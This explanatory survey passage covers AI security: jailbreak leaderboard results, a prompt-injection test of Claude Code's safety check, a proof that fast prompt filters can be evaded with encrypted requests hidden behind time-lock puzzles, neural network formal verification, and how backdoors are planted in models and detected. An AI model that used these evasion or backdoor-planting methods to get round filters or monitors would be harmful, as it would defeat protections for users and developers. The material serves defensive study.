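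The non-profit FAR.AI compared several companies' models in June and July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques and had an expert design another 500. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

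| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Among 500 expert-designed | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These results are good evidence of large differences between companies, but they don't show that the two strongest models are secure. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to the model's responses, such as the AI Security Institute's. They tested complete services, so the results don't separate the effect of the filters from that of the models' safety training.

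The automatic grader also missed about a third of successful jailbreaks on biology. If it missed them evenly across requests, a jailbreak that worked every time would be scored as about 67% successful and wouldn't count as universal. These misses weaken the evidence from finding no universal jailbreaks in biology.

A high blocking rate can apply to only one jailbreak technique. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak that prompted the controls in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks jailbreaks its developers haven't seen.

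The gap was even wider in a test of prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming assistant. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported no successful attacks. Heaton reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Repeating the 72 scenarios measured how consistently the check handled them, but not how it would handle a new one.

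Different definitions of success make such tests hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 for the capability it adds, the range of tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

### Theoretical limits on prompt filters

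In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that no fast prompt filter can protect every possible language model. Their main theorem relies on three conditions.

- The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see the model's weights or activations.
- The filter has to accept ordinary prompts, and there are many different ones.
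- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors.

In one such puzzle, the solver must find r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. The solver has to start with r and then, t times in a row, square the latest result and take the remainder. With r = 2, t = 5 and n = 33, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The puzzle's creator knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so she can replace the exponent 2^5 = 32 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 12. She then calculates 2^12 mod 33 and also gets 4. For large numbers, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

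The proof uses the puzzle's answer as the key to an encrypted request. A language model normally writes text by making random choices among likely tokens. If an encrypted message, which looks random, determines those choices instead, the resulting prompt reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the message from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

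Ordinary language models don't decode prompts this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived. The theorem rules out a method that works for every model, but a filter may still work well for a particular one.

Two further theorems cover slower filters, including any whose running time grows only as a power of the input's length. They rely on more widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or hold the private key that matches a public one, so the model would in effect contain a backdoor.

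Output filters have limits too. Ball and colleagues constructed a case in which no efficient filter can tell harmful replies from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. Their construction requires harm that is itself hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is easy to build when a reply openly contains prohibited instructions.

The main theorem doesn't rule out filters that use as much computation as the model, or defences that read its activations. In the proof, the model has to decrypt the request before following it, so a probe might find the decrypted request in the activations, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The theorem doesn't apply to Anthropic's production system, which reads both the activations and the reply.

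## Proving properties of a model before release

A test can prove that a system fails by finding an input that makes it fail, but if the test finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Formal verification tries to prove that a model meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, notes that for ordinary program code, formal verification gives proofs that a computer can check but requires a lot of modelling work.

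The sets contain far too many inputs to test one at a time. Even if each colour value can change by at most 1/255, a small colour image has about 10^1,466 possible versions. A verifier covers them all by calculating with ranges of values instead of single images. Most of these proofs don't depend on random samples, unlike the certificates from randomised smoothing.

### Writing a property

A property states which inputs it covers and what the model must do on all of them. Local robustness, the most common property, covers the surroundings of one image. If x is an image with correct label c, and f_j is the model's score for class j, the property is

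for every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′_i ≤ 1 for all i: f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every j ≠ c.

A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover another photograph, so engineers repeat the proof for many test images. They report certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the property. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, because a proof may fail only because the verifier is too weak. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images.

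*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between verification tools. One benchmark includes a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that was trained to be provably robust and had a clean accuracy of 83.5%. For perturbations of up to 2/255, a verifier proved robustness for 66.0% of test images and ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

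At 8/255, a similar network had a clean accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The best adversarially trained model described earlier reached 75.3% accuracy at the same perturbation limit, but only against the attacks testers tried. A team that requires proofs currently has to accept a much less accurate model.

Other properties come from an application's rules. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and researchers have built 45 small neural networks to select its turn advisories. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and gives a score for each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the advisories, "clear of conflict", means the pilot doesn't need to turn.

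Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. One requires the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and approaching head-on. This property covers every input that meets all the following conditions.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
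| Its heading relative to one's own | At least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Speed of the other aircraft | At least 960 feet per second |

Verification tools usually take a description of a counterexample to the property as input. Here, a counterexample is an input within these ranges for which the "clear of conflict" score is less than or equal to all four of the other scores. If the tool shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

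Some properties compare two inputs. For instance, if a database uses a network to estimate how many records match a query, a wider query should never produce a smaller estimate. The competition's older file format could not express such a comparison directly, because it allowed only one run of one network. A new version released in 2026 allows several.

### Interval bounds

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1, and calculates

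y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5.

ReLU(a) equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. If y is the correct class's score minus another class's score, the property to prove is y > 0.

The simplest verifier calculates the smallest and largest possible value at each step.

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so its ReLU also lies between 0 and 2.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
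3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The bound of −0.5 is below 0, so it doesn't prove the property, but it isn't a counterexample either. The output could be −0.5 only if the first ReLU were 0, which requires x₁ = 0, and the second were 1, which requires x₁ = 1. Interval calculation doesn't account for both terms using the same x₁.

For a neuron that calculates b + Σ w_i x_i, where each x_i lies between l_i and u_i, the general rule for the lower end is

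b + Σ (w_i l_i where w_i ≥ 0) + Σ (w_i u_i where w_i < 0).

The upper end is given by the same formula with l_i and u_i swapped. Computing the intervals takes only about twice as much work as running the network once, but the errors usually grow from layer to layer. Developers can reduce them by penalising wide intervals during training.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. If a lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

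αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

A ReLU neuron is called unstable if its input can be either positive or negative. If the sign is fixed, the ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU is exactly x₁ + x₂. The second neuron is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. Since y subtracts this ReLU, its lower bound needs the upper line, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting both gives

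y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≥ 0.

The bound has improved from −0.5 to 0. It now rules out a negative lead but not a tie, so the verifier still can't prove y > 0.

In a deep network, the CROWN method starts at the output and substitutes lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. A later version, α-CROWN, also searches for the line slopes, α, that give the best bound. Other tools use zonotopes or star sets, geometric shapes that also represent how values depend on one another.

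### Encoding the network for a solver

A network can also be written as a set of equations and inequalities for a general-purpose solver. For an unstable neuron with input a and output z, mixed-integer programming uses a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

These inequalities force z to be 0 if δ = 0 and to equal a if δ = 1. The solver then looks for the smallest y that satisfies every inequality in the network. In the example, that is 0.5, so the property holds.

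The number of combinations of δ makes the problem hard. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, and if all of them were unstable, there would be 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Solvers avoid checking most of them by first letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve but the answer less exact. In the example, this gives a bound of 0, the same as the straight lines did. The solver gets this bound at x₁ = x₂ = 0, δ = 0.5 and z = 0.5, although the real ReLU would give 0.

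Satisfiability solvers decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, uses this approach to avoid checking all combinations of neurons being on or off. If it finds that no violation is possible when neuron 3 is on and neuron 8 is off, it skips every other combination that includes those two states.

### Branch and bound

Most of the leading tools combine fast bounds with a search through cases.

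1. Calculate bounds for the whole set of inputs. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Look for a counterexample with an ordinary attack, such as projected gradient descent. If one exists, stop.
3. Split the problem in two, either by the sign of an unstable neuron's input or by cutting an input's range in half.
4. Repeat these steps for each part. The property holds only if the tool proves it for every part.

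In the example, the second neuron is unstable, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU is 0, so y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU is x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 2x₂ + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so y is always at least 0.5. This bound is exact, because y equals 0.5 when both inputs are 0.

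The second case also needs the linear calculation. If the verifier used plain intervals after the split, x₁ − x₂ could still be as large as 1, and the bound would stay at −0.5. Plain intervals can succeed if the verifier splits the inputs instead, but they need more cases.

| Method | Cases | Proven lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 0 |
| Intervals, with each input's range cut in half | 4 | 0 |
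| Intervals, with each input's range cut in three | 9 | 0.17 |
| Linear bounds, split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 0.5 |

Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but not for images. For an image with 3,072 input values, halving the range of each one would give 2^3,072 cases. Tools that verify image classifiers therefore tend to split on neurons instead.

A sound verifier never proves a false property, and a complete one always reaches an answer given enough time. Intervals and linear bounds alone are sound but incomplete, because they may fail to prove a true property however long they run. Branch and bound on ReLU neurons can be complete, but the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron. The general problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

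### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. It tests tools on instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion.

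The 2026 competition's regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances and a maximum score of 2,400. An extended track, for benchmarks that received fewer votes from participants, had another 245 instances. The table shows the four leading tools in the regular track. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The maximum score that year was 1,600.

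| Tool | Score, 2026 | Proofs, 2026 | Counterexamples, 2026 | Wrong answers, 2026 | Score, 2025 | Instances solved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 1,567 | 2,575 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | Did not enter | Did not enter |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,228 | 2,092 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,430 | 2,437 |

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won both years. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code. Its second place suggests that an AI assistant can now help to produce a competitive verifier quickly, although the researchers already had long experience in the field.

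α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular instances in 2026 and about 95% in 2025. These shares don't show whether the tools improved, because the organisers moved seven benchmarks into the regular track from the extended one and added a new one. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark in both years, the tool went from 129 to 160 of 200 instances, though the two sets may have contained different images.

The high overall share also reflects many easy instances. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple, which tries one attack and then linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 instances, or 46%. Developers can also tune their tools for each benchmark, so an engineer who runs a tool without tuning it may get worse results.

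Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. An instance counts as solved whether the tool proves the property or finds a violation. The networks met the property in 139 instances and violated it in 47.

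### Why parameter count misleads

The 2026 results show that the number of parameters in the largest network a tool can handle is by itself a poor measure of the limits of verification, though people often use it as one. The table gives the instances that α,β-CROWN solved on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
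| safeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

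The tool solved every instance for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of the instances for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The VGGNet-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. If only one pixel can vary, most of the network's internal values barely change, and the bounds stay tight. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a tool can divide the input range into small boxes however many parameters the networks have.

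The vision-transformer benchmark is hard partly because a transformer multiplies internal values that all depend on the image and passes some of them through a softmax. Straight lines approximate both steps less well than they approximate a ReLU. The benchmark's developers also removed the images on which simple linear bounds succeed or a strong attack finds a counterexample, so the 62% that the tool solved is a share of the harder images that remained.

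These transformers are also much smaller and less accurate than models in ordinary use, with two or three layers and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 59.8% and 62.2%. The perturbation budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The 2025 competition used the same two models, and the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, did no better in 2026, proving 123 of the 200 instances compared with 125 the year before.

Training also affects how often the verifier finishes in time. The provably robust networks mentioned earlier include a wide version trained for a budget of 2/255 and another trained for 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the first and 1.3% for the second, even though the second was checked against changes four times as large. Training for a larger budget probably leaves fewer neurons unstable.

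The Relusplitter benchmark provides the clearest evidence that unstable neurons make verification harder. It rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while giving the same output for every input. The property being checked remains true or false as before, but is harder to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances and PyRAT solved 94. An engineer judging whether a proof is feasible should therefore ask how many inputs can vary and by how much, which operations the network uses, and how many neurons stay unstable over the input set.

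### What a proof about text covers

The safeNLP benchmark tests text classifiers, so it uses two collections of sentences instead of defining its input sets by pixel changes. One contains questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other contains medical queries. A filter could use such a classifier to recognise these questions, so that a chatbot reveals that it is a machine or avoids giving harmful medical advice.

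The benchmark's developers build each property in four steps.

1. Take a sentence from the class that the filter should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Create variations that should keep its meaning. One program changes characters and words, and a language model rephrases whole sentences.
3. Convert every version into an embedding of 30 numbers with a separate model, Sentence-BERT.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings, and require the network to put every point in the box in the right class.

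If each embedding had two numbers instead of 30, three versions of a sentence might have the embeddings (0.20, 0.50), (0.30, 0.40) and (0.25, 0.70). The box around them runs from 0.20 to 0.30 in the first direction and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the second. A fourth version at (0.35, 0.50) falls outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it, even if it has the same meaning.

The box also contains points that no sentence produces. In 2026, the two leading tools solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and an attacker may not be able to type any sentence that produces it. The box could also contain an unrelated sentence, which the property would then require the network to misclassify.

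A safeNLP proof therefore covers the generated variations and any other sentence whose embedding falls in the box. The proof takes Sentence-BERT's output as given, so it doesn't verify the larger model that turns text into numbers. The verified network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The benchmark's developers suggest using such networks to screen inputs for larger language models, but a proof about the screening network doesn't cover the language model.

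### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier can contain bugs. If it wrongly reports a counterexample, an engineer can run the model on that input and see the mistake. A false proof is more dangerous because it gives the engineer no specific input to check.

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 regular track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such cases. Its developer attributed its poor results partly to a last-minute bug that made it write out invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 cases, nnenum had 58, and even α,β-CROWN had one. These totals combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs, so they don't show how many of the errors were dangerous.

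Some tools give answers that aren't strict proofs. SobolBox runs the network on many well-spread inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if those extremes don't violate it. Its developer describes these results as unsound. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Engineers therefore need to know which method produced a "verified" result.

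The competition includes two benchmarks that test the verifiers themselves. In SAT ReLU, a program generates 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't. It turns each into a network with a property that fails only if the formula has a solution, so the right answer is known in advance. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its developers hid so that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. This exposes tools that assume a property holds because their attacks failed.

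Some other benchmarks can't expose such errors. In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The competition awarded it full points because no other tool had a counterexample. But the benchmark's developers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools as a result. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its result could be an advance, but it needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

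Engineers can reduce the risk by running two verifiers that share little code and by testing each on problems with known answers. A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to write a proof that a much simpler program can check. Researchers have begun to develop verifiers that do this for neural networks, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Rounding that differs between machines

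Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Subtracting first, then adding 1, gives 1. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

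These differences matter when two classes have nearly equal scores. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance for such differences and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

On CIFAR-100, the ranking depended on whether the judges allowed a tolerance. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19. NNV ranked first without the tolerance, but scored zero with it because the judges counted 19 of its proofs as wrong.

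In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs and ran every counterexample with the same version of the same software. A counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earns full points, but it no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof. A proof and a counterexample for the same instance can therefore both earn points. On a benchmark of 50 cruise-control instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance must have received both answers. No tool lost points on this benchmark.

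A team can avoid most borderline cases by proving a stronger property, such as that the correct class leads by at least 0.001 rather than by more than 0. This margin is enough if rounding on the chosen hardware never changes the lead by that much. Some verifiers also round their own bounds outwards. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't say this for graphics processors.

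### A deployed model that differs from the verified one

A proof applies only to the exact network that the verifier checked. Suppose retraining changes the example network's second term from −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to −1.6 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is now 1 − 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the property no longer holds. Storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory changes them much less, but can still invalidate a proof with a narrow margin.

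Developers also often simplify a network so that a verifier can handle it. The vision-transformer benchmark replaces layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse. The benchmark based on YOLO, an object detector, replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. Another benchmark is based on a database index that uses several small networks and a switch to choose between them. Because many tools can't handle the switch, the developers trained one large network to do the same job. A proof about any of these substitutes does not apply to the original network.

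The steps around the network can also differ between verification and deployment. If a car's software resizes each camera frame before classification, a limit of 1/255 on changes to the resized image isn't equivalent to the same limit on changes to the original frame. Engineers should therefore verify the file they plan to release, include the preparation steps in the property where possible, and repeat the proof after any change to the weights or the software that runs them.

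### A property that omits the real hazard

A correct proof gives no protection against failures that the property doesn't rule out. The ACAS Xu property described earlier forbids "clear of conflict" when another aircraft approaches head-on, but a network that advised a turn into that aircraft's path would still satisfy it. The property also covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, so it doesn't apply to an aircraft 1,400 feet away.

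The hazard is a near collision, which depends on a series of advisories and on how the pilots respond. Sasaki and colleagues describe a separate competition for verifying complete control systems. One of its cases, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The property to prove is that the aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

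A verifier then has to track the aircraft's motion as well as the network. After a "clear of conflict" advisory, the pilot may accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or do neither. If the advisory stays in force for ten seconds and the pilot makes one choice per second, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences.

Daggitt (2025), who works on languages for writing such properties, divides the reasoning into separate proofs. Applied to an aircraft, they form a chain.

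1. State what the whole system must do, such as avoid near collisions.
2. Find a property of the controller in ordinary units, such as feet, and prove that it guarantees the first statement, given how aircraft move.
3. Translate that property into the numbers the network uses, and prove that the translation is correct.
4. Prove the translated property of the network with a verifier.

VNN-COMP tests only the last step, and engineers can easily make mistakes in the others. The ACAS Xu networks use rescaled inputs, so a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes a range from about −0.3035 to −0.2986. Scores can also have different meanings in different systems, as ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score while VerticalCAS issues the one with the highest. If an engineer copied a property from one to the other without reversing it, the verifier's proof could be correct but useless.

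Even the units can be wrong. Sasaki and colleagues list an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. They almost certainly mean feet per minute. A verifier would accept either unit, because it has no information about how fast an aircraft can climb.

Doing the whole chain in a single program is difficult. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks each step, suit the reasoning about aircraft. But Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down in such a prover may crash the prover, because even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. Engineers therefore have to pass results between tools, and each transfer is another place where the property can change.

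The description of the aircraft's surroundings in the VerticalCAS case is also limited, because it assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying horizontally on a constant path. A proof based on that assumption doesn't cover encounters in which the other aircraft starts to climb.

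## Checking a model for planted backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a yellow square in a photograph or a rare phrase in a prompt. An attacker who plants a backdoor creates a weakness instead of having to search for one in the finished model, and can use the same trigger on many inputs.

Accuracy tests miss backdoors because ordinary test inputs don't contain the trigger. Suppose a classifier labels any road sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. If none of 10,000 test photographs contains such a square, the classifier can score as well as a clean one. Testers can't try every possible trigger, since a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers. Local robustness proofs don't help, because a bright square is a much larger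 change than they usually cover.

### How backdoors enter a model

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, for instance by publishing altered text on websites where developers collect it. A dishonest supplier can train a backdoor into a model before delivering it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) also considers an attacker who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning (further training) and uploads the result under a similar name. Attackers can also edit the weights directly, which usually takes far fewer examples than fine-tuning. They can change the architecture too, but a buyer can spot this more easily by comparing the network's definition with the published design.

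Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from malware hidden in a model's code or files. Malware scanners look for malicious code, so they can't find a backdoor that exists only as a pattern in the model's numerical weights.

### Checking that the file is the one its maker released

A digital signature lets a team check that nobody has altered a model since its maker signed it.

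1. **Hash the files.** The maker runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. **Sign the hashes.** The maker signs the list of hashes with a private key that nobody else has.
3. **Verify the copy.** The user recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files and checks the signature against the maker's identity.

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a tool that signs and verifies models of any size and format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which hosts the project, notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it. The verification command shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the signer's expected identity. Otherwise, an impostor could sign a tampered copy under his own name and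 the signature would still be valid.

A provenance record adds information about how the maker produced the model, such as the code and data used. Google (2023) recommended combining signatures with SLSA, a framework for provenance records in conventional software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims to make such records tamper-proof.

A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor. Its maker may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages before signing it, so the team still has to inspect how the model behaves.

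### Reconstructing a possible trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach. For each class t, a program searches for a small patch that makes the model assign most clean images to t. It minimises

average over clean x of L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ Σ m.

Here f is the model, L is the loss, p is a pattern, and m is a mask with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. A value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps the patch small.

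The program then compares the sizes of the patches. Suppose most classes need a patch of 80 to 120 pixels, but "speed limit" needs only nine. If the median is 100 pixels and the typical distance from it is 10, the "speed limit" patch is about nine times that far below the median. The program flags the model and returns the patch as a possible trigger.

Clean models can also have classes that are easy to reach. Reese and colleagues found that these "natural trojans", such as a learned association between cows and grass, often cause false positives. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) notes that existing defences rely heavily on per-class statistics, so they may also miss a backdoor that doesn't make one class stand out.

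Text is harder to search for triggers because a program can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel, and a language model has no short list of classes. Some words also change the answer even in a clean model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that "magnificent" naturally makes a model more likely to rate a review "positive", so a scanner has to exclude such words.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how BAIT, a scanner from 2025, reconstructs the attacker's chosen output rather than searching for the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to many ordinary prompts. For most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, but if a token begins the attacker's output, a backdoored model tends to continue with the same sequence whatever the prompt, and BAIT flags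 the model.

### Classifying models from their weights

A program can also inspect a model without running it.

1. It calculates statistics for each layer's weights, such as their mean, spread and singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.
2. It trains a classifier on these statistics from models already labelled clean or backdoored.
3. It applies the classifier to the model under inspection.

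The US intelligence research agency IARPA tested such methods in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. The standards institute NIST kept the test models on its own servers, and research teams submitted backdoor detectors without seeing them. According to Reese and colleagues, one team's weight classifier had an AUC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds. Its AUC was 0.75 on object-detection models and 0.72 in one malware-detection round.

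The teams usually had labelled training models from the same round, so they knew roughly what kinds of backdoor to expect. Later rounds provided fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round, and that weight analysis worked less well on large models. Trigger reconstruction took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach overall.

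Fine-tuned models are easier to inspect if the original is available, because a detector can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested this approach on small language models. The detector caught every backdoored model but also flagged two of six clean ones, because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. An unusual training history can therefore make a clean model look suspicious, though rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

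### Looking for anomalies in activations

A trigger may leave a clear pattern in a model's internal values even if the weights look normal. Reese and colleagues describe a simple probe. Testers average the internal values separately for inputs that set off the backdoor and for other inputs, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores each new input by how far its internal values lie along that direction.

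The testers trained probes on 40 language models, some with several backdoors. Probes at the best layer for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's output immediately followed the trigger during training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text.

Training these probes required inputs containing the trigger, which a buyer wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier probes that achieved an AUC above 0.99 after training on generic pairs of contrasting prompts. Such a probe could monitor a model in use, but it would detect a backdoor before release only if a tester happened to enter the trigger.

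Detecting a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily provide a way to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers trained language models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch.

### Scanners for language models in 2025 and 2026

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner at Microsoft that exploits this tendency (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

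1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects its output under 510 different settings.
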